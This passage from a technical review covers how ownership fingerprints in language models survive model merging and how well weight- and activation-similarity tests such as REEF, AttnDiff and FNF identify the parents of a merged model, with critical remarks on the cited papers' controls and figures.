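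Some of the results still support the researchers' conclusion. The averaged merges that had completely lost the fingerprint refused at most 22% of forbidden requests, no better than WizardMath alone. Whoever made such a merge would have lost the ability they presumably wanted along with the mark. In another test, the researchers used DARE with TIES and kept only 5% of the parents' changes. This removed the fingerprint but also left the merge below the standard on both abilities. When they kept 10%, both abilities and the fingerprint came back.

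With only eight prompts, the gap between 75% and 62.5% is a single response, so the exact point where detection starts to fail is uncertain.

Some watermarks slightly bias the choice of each token as the model generates text. Cong and colleagues note that merging can't remove these, since they don't depend on the weights. But anyone who downloads the weights controls the generation step and can leave the watermark out.

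### MergePrint and the simulated merge

Averaging a marked model into a merge at a share of 0.3 shrinks the mark's weight changes to 30% of their original size. If the owner trained the marked response only strongly enough to appear with the full changes, the merged model will probably give an ordinary response instead.

Yamabe, Waseda and colleagues (2024), in *MERGEPRINT*, trained a mark to work at reduced strength from the start. An owner can't know what other models will go into a future merge, so they used the base model as a stand-in:

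θ(simulated merge) = θ(base) + α(θ(owner) − θ(base))

In the four-weight example, A's first weight is 1.02 and the base model's is 1.00, so a simulated merge with α = 0.1 has 1.002. The rest of the method goes as follows:

1. Choose a response. A single word, such as "transformer", works well.
2. Optimise the prompt. Start from a random string of 32 tokens and replace one token at a time, keeping the replacements that make the response likelier in a simulated merge with α = 0.3. The replacements come from greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that researchers first developed for attacking language models.
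3. Embed the response. Adjust the owner's weights until a simulated merge with α = 0.1 gives the response to that prompt.
4. Test a suspect model. Send it the prompt many times and count how often the output begins with the chosen word.

For a prompt x and response y, the second step minimises

loss(simulated merge; x, y) − 0.001 × loss(base; x, y)

The second term discourages prompts that also work on the base model, since those could lead to false accusations against its other descendants. The search also stops if the base model's loss on the response falls below 3.5, equivalent to a probability of about 3% for a one-token response.

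Finding a good prompt first leaves less to change in the third step, which took 18 training steps. The whole procedure took seven to eight minutes on one graphics processor, compared with about half an hour for the instructional fingerprint. WizardMath's benchmark scores changed by an average of 0.15 percentage points.

The value of α in the third step matters most for merging. With α at 0.1, only a tenth of any change to the owner's weights reaches the simulated merge, so training has to continue until that tenth is enough to produce the mark. When Yamabe and colleagues used larger values of α, the mark was more easily lost in merges where the owner's model had a small share.

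MergePrint was detected much more reliably than earlier marks. When WizardMath carried the mark and was merged with Llama-2-7B-chat, the detection rate was 100% at every share tested, from 0.1 to 0.9, with both task arithmetic and TIES. In the same task arithmetic test, the instructional fingerprint's detection rate was 8% at a share of 0.5 and 0% at 0.3. When the chat model carried the mark instead, MergePrint's lowest rate was 86%, at a share of 0.1.

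Marks from two parents can coexist in a merged model. The researchers merged a marked WizardMath, a chat model with a different mark and an unmarked Vicuna-7B. When the three models had equal shares, both marks scored 100%. When WizardMath's share was 0.1 and the other two had 0.45 each, WizardMath's mark still scored 93% under task arithmetic.

They then added more models one at a time, keeping the shares equal. With seven parents, each share is about 0.14, still above the 0.1 that the training simulated. The mark survived all of these merges under task arithmetic. Under TIES, it disappeared when they added the seventh model, Swallow-7B, a version of Llama 2 with extensive further training on Japanese. That training probably changed Swallow's weights far more than ordinary fine-tuning does, which would give Swallow a large influence on the TIES vote.

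The Mistral results include a stranger failure. The mark was in Abel-7B-002, a mathematics model, and the other parent was Shisa-7B, a Japanese-language model. TIES merges gave 100% detection when Abel's share was 0.1 and zero at every higher share. Yamabe and colleagues argue that this isn't a weakness of the mark, because Abel's mathematical ability had not carried over either. This is convincing for shares of 0.5 and up, where the merges scored 0.06 or less in mathematics. But at 0.3, the mark was undetectable even though the merge scored 0.20, about half the score of the best averaged merges.

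The choice of response also affects whether a mark survives merging. In merges at a share of 0.5, single-word responses had a 100% success rate, ten-word sentences 66%, and random strings of characters 0%. The researchers also put 20 marks into WizardMath at once. After merging, 16 had a 100% success rate, one had 96%, and three mostly or completely failed.

MergePrint's main practical weakness is that its prompt looks like gibberish, so a host could refuse to answer such prompts or clean them up first. Randomly replacing 5% of the prompt's characters cut detection from around 100% to 46%, and replacing 20% cut it to zero.

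### Marks with natural prompts

Once an owner has shown a mark's prompt to prove ownership, other hosts can block that prompt. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) therefore assumed that each prompt works only once and looked for a way to put thousands of them into one model.

The prompts are the openings of ordinary English sentences. For each one, the researchers rank the model's possible next tokens by likelihood and set aside the top ones that together account for 80% of the probability. They then pick one of the next three tokens at random and train the model to respond with it. They call this Perinucleus sampling, after the region just outside a cell's nucleus. For example, after a sentence opening about proteins playing "a vital role", the marked model continues with "as enzymes in the body". The response is sensible but uncommon,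 so the training disturbs the model very little. The researchers put 24,576 of these marks into Llama-3.1-8B without a significant drop in performance.

For the merging test, they put 1,024 marks into the Llama-3.1-8B base model. They averaged it with either Meta's Instruct version or the original, unmarked base model:

| Share of the marked model | Merged with Instruct | Merged with the unmarked base |
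|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.7 | 86.2% | 89.8% |
| 0.5 | 61.1% | 74.1% |
| 0.2 | 10.6% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 4.9% |

The right-hand column serves as a control because the unmarked base model adds no changes of its own, so all the losses there come from dilution. At a share of 0.5, dilution accounts for about 26 points of the loss, and interference from the Instruct model's changes accounts for another 13. At 0.2, dilution alone removes nearly all of the mark. In the merges with the Instruct model, SLERP gave almost the same results as averaging.

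Nasery and colleagues emphasise that over 60% of the marks persist when the marked model's share is 0.5 or more, and argue that a lower share would make the merge less useful. That seems doubtful here, because the other parent is a finished instruction-following model, and giving it a larger share should make the merge more useful to most people.

With so many marks, losing most of them may not matter. The researchers give an upper bound on the chance that an unmarked model would match at least m of M prompts by accident, when the owner picked each response at random from k candidates:

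probability ≤ exp(−(2/M)(m − M/k)²)

With M = 1,024 and k = 3, the bound allows for about 341 accidental matches. A merge at a share of 0.5 produces about 626 matches, which puts the bound below 10⁻⁶⁸. A merge at 0.2 produces about 109, too few for the bound to help. The bound is very cautious, however, because it allows for the possibility that an unmarked model might match a third of the time, whereas the original model gave the chosen responses an average probability of just 1.4%. The 109 matches may well be good evidence, but a tester would need to compare them with the number an unmarked relative produces.

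*CTCC* (2025) describes a mark triggered by a contradiction between two turns of a conversation. For example, a user says they don't like drinking water and later says they drank three bottles today. The developers trained the model to give a fixed response to such contradictions and to reply normally to consistent follow-ups. The owner can therefore write new prompts instead of relying on a fixed list. About half of the 95 test prompts were new to the model.

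In *DNF* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the prompt has to combine a style, such as Shakespearean prose or computer code, with a specific choice of word or variable name. Either one alone should produce an ordinary answer.

*ForgetMark* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reverses the usual idea by training the model to stop giving its original answers to 100 questions it had answered confidently. The owner then counts the questions for which a suspect model either assigns the original answer a probability below 0.001 or gives a reply that shares almost no wording with that answer.

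The next table compares detection rates at three shares, with task arithmetic or plain averaging on the left and TIES on the right.

| Mark and marked parent | Average, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | TIES, 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional fingerprint, Llama-2-7B-chat | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| MergePrint, WizardMath-7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perinucleus, Llama-3.1-8B | 61% | not tested | 4.5% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
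| CTCC, Llama-2-7B | 98% | 7% | 0% | 100% | 99% | 96% |
| DNF (Shakespeare), Mistral-7B | 97% | 0% | 0% | 99% | 59% | 4% |
| ForgetMark, Mistral-7B | 100% | 89% | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The rows come from different experiments with different models, so small differences between them mean little. But MergePrint is clearly the strongest at a share of 0.1 under averaging, where the other marks have almost disappeared. It is also the only mark here whose training simulates a merge.

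The strength of training also affects detection. The CTCC figures come from low-rank adaptation, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights. When the developers trained all the weights instead, detection at a share of 0.3 under averaging rose from 7% to 81%, but the model's average benchmark score fell from 0.536 to 0.505.

ForgetMark's results call for more caution because its evidence is the absence of an answer. A model could lack the old answers because it never learned them or because another parent's training changed them. Xu and colleagues set their thresholds using unrelated models and found almost no false alarms. For merges, the natural control is an unmarked Mistral merged with the same partner in the same way. If that merge also failed to give some of the answers, the 100% figures for TIES would be weaker evidence of ancestry.

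The ForgetMark trace also fades with further training. By the probability measure, detection fell to 87% after 1,000 steps, 61% after 5,000 and 23% after 20,000. People who merge models often fine-tune them afterwards, as Labonne did in the line that led to AlphaMonarch, so results from tests of merging alone may be too optimistic.

A more basic limitation of several of these experiments is that the marked model contributes nothing to the merge except its mark. CTCC, Perinucleus, ForgetMark and, in its Mistral test, DNF all marked a base model and then merged it with a fine-tune. These tests can show how dilution affects a mark, but not whether the mark would outlast the abilities that someone wanted to take, which Cong and colleagues tried to measure.

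### Why rare prompts and TIES often help

Xu and colleagues suggest in the DNF paper that marks with rare or distinctive prompts survive better because they are less entangled with the model's general behaviour. A natural question activates many of the same parts of the model as everyday use, and the other parent's training has probably changed how those parts respond. A string of rare words is less likely to be affected by those changes.

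Comparisons with Chain&Hash, also called HashChain, support this. Its prompts are ordinary questions, each with its own arbitrary one-word answer. In the ForgetMark experiments on Mistral, Chain&Hash had fallen to zero at a share of 0.5 under task arithmetic, while the instructional fingerprint was still at 87.5%.

The rule has exceptions, however. The *CTCC* experiments on Llama 2 gave 80% for the natural questions at the same share and zero for the instructional fingerprint. (The paper's discussion gives the opposite order. The tabulated rates look right, though, because they are multiples of 12.5% for the mark with eight prompts and of 10% for the one with ten.)

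Rare prompts are also easier for a host to filter out because they tend to have high perplexity, meaning that a language model predicts them poorly. Under GPT-2, the instructional fingerprint's prompts had a perplexity of 245, compared with 124 for ordinary instructions, 74 for CTCC's conversations and 56 for ForgetMark's questions. An owner has to weigh a fingerprint's survival in a merge against the risk that a host blocks its prompts.

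TIES helps preserve a mark for a different reason. It keeps a parent's change to a weight at full size if no other parent changed that weight much. If part of A's mark is a +0.02 change to its first weight, and B left that weight unchanged, averaging A and B at shares of 0.1 and 0.9 shrinks the change to +0.002, while TIES keeps the full +0.02.

But a mark can also lose the vote, or be too small to survive trimming. Four papers tested the instructional fingerprint at a share of 0.5 and got very different results:

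| Source | Marked parent | Other parent | Task arithmetic | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cong and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | WizardMath-7B | 75% | 100% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-chat | WizardMath-7B | 15% | 99% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | WizardMath-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 8% | 0% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Shisa-7B | Abel-7B-002 | 65% | 100% |
| Yamabe and colleagues | Abel-7B-002 | Shisa-7B | 0% | 0% |
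| *CTCC* | Llama-2-7B | WizardMath-7B | 0% | 0% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 87.5% | 100% |

Training and scoring of the mark differed slightly between the papers, which may explain the gap between the first two rows. The rows from Yamabe and colleagues are easier to compare with each other. Swapping which parent carried the mark changed the TIES result from 99% to zero in one pair and from 100% to zero in the other.

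In both pairs, the mark survived when it was in the parent whose abilities dominated the merge. For example, the TIES merges of Abel and Shisa kept most of Shisa's Japanese but hardly any of Abel's mathematics. Yamabe and colleagues likewise suggest that a mark lasts better in a model whose performance carries over well. The most likely reason is that the dominant parent's changes are larger, so more of them survive trimming and win the sign vote. If so, TIES preserves the marks of strong parents and may erase those of weak ones.

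### What a surviving mark proves

If a suspect model reliably gives the secret response and unmarked models don't, the marked model is almost certainly among its ancestors. This test can identify one parent among close relatives, which overall similarity often can't do. It also requires no candidate models beyond the owner's.

The mark may have originated in a more distant ancestor than a direct parent and passed through an earlier merge, just as the weights do. If the owner put it in a base model, every fine-tune might inherit it, and the mark would then show only which family the suspect model belongs to. *CTCC* lists this kind of inheritance among the things it has not established.

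False claims are also a risk, since someone who learns a prompt and its response could train them into another model. Nasery and colleagues propose deriving the choice of response from a secret key, so that an impostor couldn't produce a convincing set of marks later.

A mark's detection rate is a poor guide to its parent's share of a merged model. MergePrint had a detection rate of 100% for WizardMath whether that model's share was 0.1 or 0.9. Detection rates for other marks fall as the share falls, but the share at which they drop depends on the model, the merging method and the other parent. In the DNF experiments, a share of 0.4 under task arithmetic gave detection rates of 66% for Mistral, 1% for Llama 3 and 77% for Falcon 3. An owner who saw a rate of 66% in an unknown merge could not convert it into a share without knowing how the merge was made.

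A missing mark doesn't prove that a merged model has no marked parent. The parent's share may have been too small, the sign vote in TIES may have removed the mark, or a host may be filtering the prompts that would reveal it. People who know what kind of mark to expect can also try to remove it, and researchers have tested these schemes much less against deliberate removal than against ordinary merging. Owners can't mark copies already in circulation, so marks can't help identify parents that were released unmarked during the merging boom.

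### Preventing merges and marking several contributors

Some researchers have instead tried to make models unmergeable, for example by reordering the units inside each layer before release. This doesn't change the model's outputs, but averaging the model with a relative fails for the same reason that averaging two independently trained networks does.

Anyone who has the base model can try to undo this protection by matching up the units and restoring their original order. The protection also does little against layer splicing, because a layer with reordered internal units still gives the same output when copied whole. If someone does get around the protection, it leaves no evidence of ancestry.

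Another approach, *LineageMark*, puts the marks of several contributors in one model, which is the kind of record a merge needs. Its developers tested it on successive fine-tuning, where each contributor trains the model left by the previous one. In a merge, the contributions are combined at the same time, and each dilutes the others. The closest evidence for that case is still MergePrint's test with two marked parents.

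## Similarity tests and the problem of a shared base model, from late 2024

Most parents in existing merges carry no ownership mark, so a tester has to rely on intrinsic fingerprints, such as the weights or the activity inside the network while it processes a text. Measuring either requires white-box access. A similarity test compares two models' fingerprints and produces a score, usually close to 1 for models with the same base and much lower for unrelated ones.

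Such tests are good at recognising a merge's family. Some developers also report that their tests can identify its individual parents, but the evidence for this is weak because they compared merges only with their parents, not with other models derived from the same base.

### Comparing the weights

HuRef, which Zeng and colleagues first published in 2023, compares weights, and later researchers use two scores from it. The simpler one is parameter cosine similarity (PCS). It treats each model's weights as one long list and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

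PCS = (θ₁ · θ₂) / (‖θ₁‖ × ‖θ₂‖)

The numerator multiplies the two models' weights position by position and adds up the products. The denominator is the product of the two weight vectors' lengths (their Euclidean norms). Fine-tuning changes each weight so little that PCS between a model and its fine-tuned version stays close to 1. For independently trained models, PCS is close to 0 because two weights at the same position are about as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign, so the products largely cancel.

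Reordering the units inside a model defeats PCS without changing the model's outputs. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this to Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, and each reordered model's PCS with its original fell to zero.

HuRef's other score, invariant cosine similarity (ICS), is meant to withstand this. It first combines the weights into quantities that don't depend on the order of the units, and then takes the cosine. Take the earlier network with two hidden units, where one has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 3, and the other has -1 and 4. Multiplying each unit's weights and adding the products gives 2 × 3 + (-1) × 4 = 2, whichever unit comes first. HuRef does something similar with token embeddings and the weight matrices of the last layers. After reordering, ICS stayed at 0.98 for Mistral and 0.99 for Qwen but dropped to 0.19 for Llama-2. (In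 their text, Zhang and colleagues describe this as a general failure of ICS, which fits only one of their three results.)

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) ran HuRef on 27 pairs of unrelated models. All but one pair scored between -0.1 and 0.1. The exception, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, scored 0.38.

Published PCS scores are less consistent than such a simple formula would suggest. For Llama-2-7B and its fine-tune WizardMath-7B, the REEF paper reports 0.0250, while *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.9965. The higher figure is far more plausible for an ordinary fine-tune. One possible cause of the discrepancy is a change in vocabulary. An extra token adds a row of weights, which would misalign every later weight if the weights were compared as a single long list. *AttnDiff* avoids this problem by matching the models layer by layer and trimming any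 surplus weights.

### Comparing internal activity

REEF compares how two models represent the same texts. It works as follows:

1. Give both models the same 200 questions.
2. At one layer, record the activations for each question, meaning the numbers that the layer passes on.
3. For each model, make a table of how similar every pair of questions is, judged by these activations.
4. Centre the two tables, so that only differences between questions count, and take the cosine between them.

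The last two steps are called centred kernel alignment (CKA). If X holds one model's activations, with a row for each question, its table is K = XXᵀ. Writing K̄ for the centred table,

CKA = ⟨K̄₁, K̄₂⟩ / (‖K̄₁‖ × ‖K̄₂‖)

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up. Reordering a layer's units doesn't affect how similar two questions look, so it doesn't affect CKA either. The models don't need the same number of units, since each table has one row and one column per question.

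At layer 18, models derived from Llama-2-7B scored 0.9973 for similarity to it, while unrelated models scored 0.2223. Llemma-7B scored 0.9962 despite a further 700 billion tokens of training after Llama-2.

AttnDiff compares models by their attention, the part of a language model that controls how much each token draws on the tokens before it. It uses 60 pairs of sentences that differ by a single word, such as a statement that parallel lines "never" or "always" intersect. For each pair, it subtracts one attention map from the other in every attention head of every layer, and keeps the three largest singular values of the difference, which measure the strength of its main patterns. It then compares the two models' results with CKA, as REEF does, but uses sentence pairs instead of questions.

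Without the subtraction, using ordinary attention maps, Llemma scored only 0.29 with Llama-2, less than the average of 0.37 for eight unrelated models. With the subtraction, Llemma scored 0.99 and the unrelated models averaged 0.16.

The third method is adapted from brain imaging. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) use independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals, to find 64 groups of neurons in each model that tend to be active together. They track the average activity of each group, token by token, through ten passages from Wikipedia. Then they compute the rank correlation between every group in one model and every group in the other, and average each correlation over the passages. The FNF score is the highest of these 4,096 averages.

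Picking the best of so many pairs raises the score for every comparison, including those between unrelated models. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.21 with OpenLLaMA-7B and 0.30 with Amber, which other developers trained from scratch on the same architecture. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.38 with Llama-3-8B. Liu and colleagues treat a correlation above 0.5 as strong.

### The test on EvoLLM-JP-7B

All three teams tested their methods on the same merge, EvoLLM-JP-7B, a Japanese model with mathematical ability. Akiba, Shing and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI made it from a Japanese-language model, Shisa-Gamma-7B, and two mathematics models, WizardMath-7B-1.1 and Abel-7B-002 (*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, 2024). They merged the models using TIES with DARE and chose the mixing settings for each layer separately by evolutionary search, so no parent has a single share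 across the whole model.

| Score | Shisa-Gamma | WizardMath | Abel |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.9992 | 0.9990 | 0.9989 |
| ICS | 0.9992 | 0.9988 | 0.9988 |
| REEF | 0.9635 | 0.9526 | 0.9374 |
| AttnDiff | 0.9726 | 0.9561 | 0.9996 |
| FNF | 0.9595 | 0.8442 | 0.9589 |

The REEF row comes from the table in the original paper. In the text, Zhang and colleagues give the range for this merge as 0.9526 to 0.9996, which omits Abel's score and includes the score of a different model, FuseLLM. The error doesn't affect their argument much, because Abel's 0.94 is still far above REEF's usual score for unrelated models. The AttnDiff and FNF papers report the same three REEF scores to four decimal places, so the later teams probably copied them, and the matching scores shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

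Every parent scored well above the level for unrelated models on every white-box test. (AttnDiff also ran two black-box methods, and the parents scored 0.28 to 0.40 on ProFLingo and 0.77 to 0.83 on LLMmap.) From results like these, REEF concludes that its method can identify every model that went into a merge. FNF makes a similar claim, and AttnDiff reports high similarity with all the parents.

Abel has the lowest score under REEF and the highest under AttnDiff, so the order of the scores is not a guide to which model contributed most.

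Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why FNF should work on merges, but their conclusion doesn't follow. They argue that independent component analysis, which assumes that signals are linear mixtures of separate sources, should be able to separate the parents because merging mixes their weights linearly. But a network's activity is not a linear function of its weights, so averaging two models' weights doesn't average their activity. TIES also isn't a plain average. The experiment found one well-matched group of neurons for each parent, but it didn't show that different groups in the merge came from different parents.

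### How an uninvolved sibling would score

EvoLLM-JP's three parents all descend from Mistral-7B, so we would expect high similarity scores from the shared base model alone. A Mistral fine-tune unrelated to the merge might score just as high.

The four-weight example shows how this happens. The merge of A and B at shares of 0.7 and 0.3 was (1.014, -0.494, 0.186, 0.806). Its PCS with each model in the family is:

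| Model | Role | PCS with the merge |
|---|---|---|
| A | parent, share 0.7 | 0.99996 |
| Base | shared base model | 0.99990 |
| B | parent, share 0.3 | 0.99981 |
| C | uninvolved sibling | 0.99969 |

A tester who saw only C's score, 0.9997, would have every reason to call C a parent. It is higher than the PCS of any of EvoLLM-JP's real parents. (The comparison is only illustrative because, relative to the size of their weights, EvoLLM-JP and its parents differ more than the toy models do.)

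C does come last here, but the ranking is unreliable because the base outscores B, and so will any sibling that has barely moved from the base. Suppose a lightly trained sibling D differs from the base only in its third weight, which is 0.205. The merge has moved that weight the other way, to 0.186, yet D still scores 0.99986, ahead of B. The weights that all the models inherited dominate the cosine, so a parent's own changes have little effect on the score. For this reason, some researchers in 2026 subtracted the base before comparing.

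AttnDiff compares Mistral-7B-v0.3 with two of its fine-tunes, AQUA-7B and spellcheck-mistral, which score 0.9936 and 0.9997. CKA is a cosine, so these scores correspond to angles of about 6.5 and 1.4 degrees. The angle between the two fine-tunes can't be more than the sum, 7.9 degrees, so on the same sentences they must score at least 0.99 with each other. Neither is a parent of the other, yet 0.99 is higher than EvoLLM-JP's AttnDiff scores with two of its three actual parents. The same calculation works for PCS.

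Direct measurements exist for REEF and FNF. Liu and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-chat with four other descendants of Llama-2 to test whether the fingerprint survives heavy training. The comparison also serves as a sibling control, since none of the four was made from the chat model. The closest was Chinese-Llama-2-7B.

| Score | EvoLLM-JP's three parents | Two siblings |
|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.9989 to 0.9992 | at least 0.999 (AQUA-7B and spellcheck-mistral) |
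| REEF | 0.937 to 0.964 | 0.998 (Llama-2-7B-chat and Chinese-Llama-2-7B) |
| AttnDiff | 0.956 to 0.9996 | at least 0.99 (AQUA-7B and spellcheck-mistral) |
| FNF | 0.844 to 0.960 | 0.964 (Llama-2-7B-chat and Chinese-Llama-2-7B) |

Siblings don't always score this high. Vicuna-7B, another Llama-2 fine-tune, scored only 0.74 with the chat model under CKA and 0.60 under FNF. A sibling can therefore score higher or lower than a true parent, and a tester with only one score can't tell which.

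The right-hand column compares fine-tunes with each other, but the question is how a sibling scores with a merge. The problem is probably worse when the merge is a plain average, because averaging shrinks each parent's changes and so brings the merge closer to the base and the rest of the family. In the toy example, C is 0.040 away from both A and B, but only 0.036 from their merge.

In their merge tests, none of the three teams compared EvoLLM-JP with a Mistral fine-tune that wasn't merged into it. The AttnDiff team measured how well its method separates 36 derivatives of Llama-2-7B from 33 models in other families. That experiment helps in judging false alarms between families, but not within one.

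REEF's developers set out to distinguish models built on another model from models trained from scratch, and they had in mind companies that pass off a lightly modified Llama as their own work. Liu and colleagues say that FNF identifies a model's "family affiliation". Telling siblings apart was not the main aim of either test. If Mistral AI wanted to know whether EvoLLM-JP came from its model, a high score would be a good answer, even though every other Mistral fine-tune scores high too. The results also show that merging three models didn't hide any of them, which wasn't guaranteed. Only the step from "all the parents score high" to "the test identifies the parents" needs a sibling control.

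Such a control would require few resources. Someone could take a merge with a published recipe, collect a few dozen sibling models (fine-tunes of the same base that didn't go into the merge), and test whether the parents rank above them in similarity to the merge. The siblings would need to vary in how much they were trained, since lightly trained ones are the most likely to outrank a real parent.

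### FuseLLM-7B, a student of three models

REEF and AttnDiff were also tested on FuseLLM-7B, which started as Llama-2-7B. Its developers then trained it to imitate the output probabilities of three teachers: the original Llama-2-7B, OpenLLaMA-7B and MPT-7B. Both papers call this "distribution merging". No weights from OpenLLaMA or MPT went into FuseLLM, so neither is a parent in the sense used for ordinary merges.

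| Score | Llama-2 | OpenLLaMA | MPT | Usual score for unrelated models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | 0.9997 | 0.0194 | 0.0000 | close to 0 |
| ICS | 0.1043 or 0.9986 | 0.2478 | 0.1014 | -0.1 to 0.1 |
| REEF | 0.9996 | 0.6713 | 0.6200 | 0.22 to 0.24 |
| AttnDiff | 0.9962 | 0.7953 | 0.7851 | 0.16 on average |

PCS gives the right answer about the weights: they came from Llama-2 and nowhere else. (The two ICS figures for Llama-2 come from the REEF and AttnDiff papers respectively. The second must be closer to the truth, as two models with a PCS of 0.9997 have almost identical weights.)

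The activity scores for OpenLLaMA and MPT are harder to interpret. They are well above the usual level for unrelated models, and both teams take this as a sign that their methods can detect the influence of all three teachers. But FuseLLM's activity is nearly identical to Llama-2's, so the other two teachers can have changed it only slightly. By the same reasoning about angles, if FuseLLM scores 0.9996 with Llama-2 and 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA, then Llama-2 must score at least 0.65 with OpenLLaMA on the same questions, and at least about 0.60 with MPT. Nearly all of FuseLLM's resemblance to these two models would therefore have existed before its training began.

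That would also be odd, because REEF reports elsewhere that Llama-2 and OpenLLaMA have low similarity, and Liu and colleagues measured a CKA of 0.42 between OpenLLaMA and the Llama-2 chat model. The missing control is again simple. It would score Llama-2 against OpenLLaMA and MPT under the same conditions as FuseLLM.

For AttnDiff, Zhang and colleagues report this control for MPT, a score of 0.2193 between Llama-2 and MPT, and it contradicts their FuseLLM result. FuseLLM scores 0.9962 with Llama-2, so its score with MPT can't be higher than about 0.30 on the same sentences, yet they report 0.7851. Either the conditions differed or one of the figures is wrong.

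REEF's results for a related model, FuseChat-7B, have a clearer problem. FuseChat-7B's reported scores with its three sources are 0.9278, 0.9701 and 0.9991. The table lists the same three numbers in the same order earlier, for pruned versions of Llama-2 (copies with some of the weights removed). This looks like a copying error, and it undermines the claim that only REEF detected FuseChat's sources.

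An activity score also needs a baseline measured in the same way, because unrelated models' scores vary with the set-up. In REEF's tests, the gap between Llama-2's relatives and unrelated models was about 0.8 on questions from TruthfulQA and about 0.5 on ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. In the FNF paper, CKA reached 0.91 for ChatGLM2-6B and Llama-3-8B, which have no known connection. Against that baseline, REEF's scores for FuseLLM's other two teachers would look unremarkable, as would a score of 0.90 for a supposed parent.

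### Trace: same series or same base?

Two models can be similar even if neither inherited weights from the other. Developers often release a series of models in several sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, with similar architectures and training. FNF gives the instruction-tuned versions of these two a score of 0.54. It gives a similar score, 0.57, to Mistral-7B and SOLAR-10.7B, even though SOLAR was built from Mistral's layers. A tester therefore couldn't tell from a score of 0.55 whether one model inherited weights from the other.

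Chen and colleagues designed a weight-based score, Trace, with this distinction in mind. For each weight matrix W, they compute its overall size:

t(W) = √(sum of the squared entries of W)

Trace compares two models by the sizes of their matrices. It measures size with the Frobenius norm, which is described as spectral because it equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The sizes from the first layer to the last form a profile for each of seven types of matrix. If one model has more layers, the method stretches the shorter profile to match. The Trace score is the correlation between the two models' profiles, averaged over the seven types.

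The scores fell into three groups:

| Relationship | Number of pairs | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Independent origin | 27 | 0.31 on average |
| Same series, different size | 10 | 0.65 on average, 0.93 at most |
| Same base model | 20 | at least 0.997 |

The gap between the last two groups is wide, so a score above 0.99 is good evidence of a shared base. Two older weight-based methods also separated these groups perfectly, but Trace is better at separating the first two. Under Trace, a randomly chosen same-series pair outscored a randomly chosen independent pair 85% of the time, compared with 66% for the better of the older methods. These two groups still overlap somewhat. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, an independent pair, scored 0.62, while the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2, a same-series pair, scored 0.45.

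Scores in the middle group are also fragile. Chen and colleagues repeated the tests after adding a tiny amount of random noise to the weights, and describe the scores as stable. Most were, but the score for Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B fell from 0.62 to 0.03, and the score for Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B fell from 0.87 to 0.43. The noise did not affect scores for pairs with a shared base, which is the result that matters for merges.

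Trace is close to 1 throughout a family, so it can't distinguish parents from siblings. Chen and colleagues therefore added a second score, subspace alignment, for models with a shared base. To compute it, they find the 256 main directions of each weight matrix and measure how far fine-tuning has rotated them, concentrating on the directions and layers that moved most. This score varies a lot within a family. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,200 examples lowered its alignment with the base to 0.976, and using all 52,000 lowered it to 0.889. For Qwen3-4B and its "Thinking" version, the score was 0.184.

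They tried both scores on one merge, a SLERP combination of two fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. One parent had been trained with DPO, the preference training method also used for AlphaMonarch, and the other with PPO, a form of reinforcement learning.

| Merge compared with | Trace | Subspace alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1.000 | 0.965 |
| DPO parent | 1.000 | 0.978 |
| PPO parent | 1.000 | 0.972 |

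Trace doesn't distinguish between the three models, but subspace alignment ranks both parents above the base. PCS did worse in the toy example, where it ranked the base above B. The margins are small, though, and for one of the seven matrix types the base scored higher than either parent. Chen and colleagues didn't compare the merge with an uninvolved sibling, although they had a suitable one in a third fine-tune of the same base. That model was trained with a method called RAFT, and its alignment with the base is 0.961.

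## Tests with error rates, and tests for spliced layers, from 2025

REEF, AttnDiff and FNF give a similarity score but no fixed threshold for deciding that two models are related. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, proposed a test that instead gives a p-value, the probability of a match at least this close if the two models were unrelated. A tester who claims that two models are related only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will be wrong for about one in a hundred unrelated pairs. The test can show that a merged model is related to another model, but not whether that other model is one of its parents. A related test compares models layer by layer, which suits spliced models.

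### Shuffled copies of a model

The null hypothesis, which the test may reject, is that the two models' weights are statistically independent. Zhu and colleagues treat only the starting weights as random, so two models that began from separate random draws count as independent even if their developers used the same training data or trained one to imitate the other. FuseLLM-7B therefore counts as independent of OpenLLaMA and MPT, two of its three teachers, because its training started from Llama-2's weights.

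To calculate a p-value, a tester has to know how similar unrelated models look. Nobody can afford to train thousands of large models to find out, so the researchers simulate them by shuffling. Reordering a layer's hidden units leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Random starting weights make every order equally likely, and the usual training algorithms treat all units alike. A shuffled copy is therefore just as likely an outcome of the original training as the model itself. The test has three steps:

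1. Measure the similarity between model 1 and model 2, for example by the straight-line distance between their weights.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of model 1 at random and measure again. Do this T times.
3. Count the shuffled copies that are more similar to model 2 than the original is. The p-value is (1 + count) / (T + 1).

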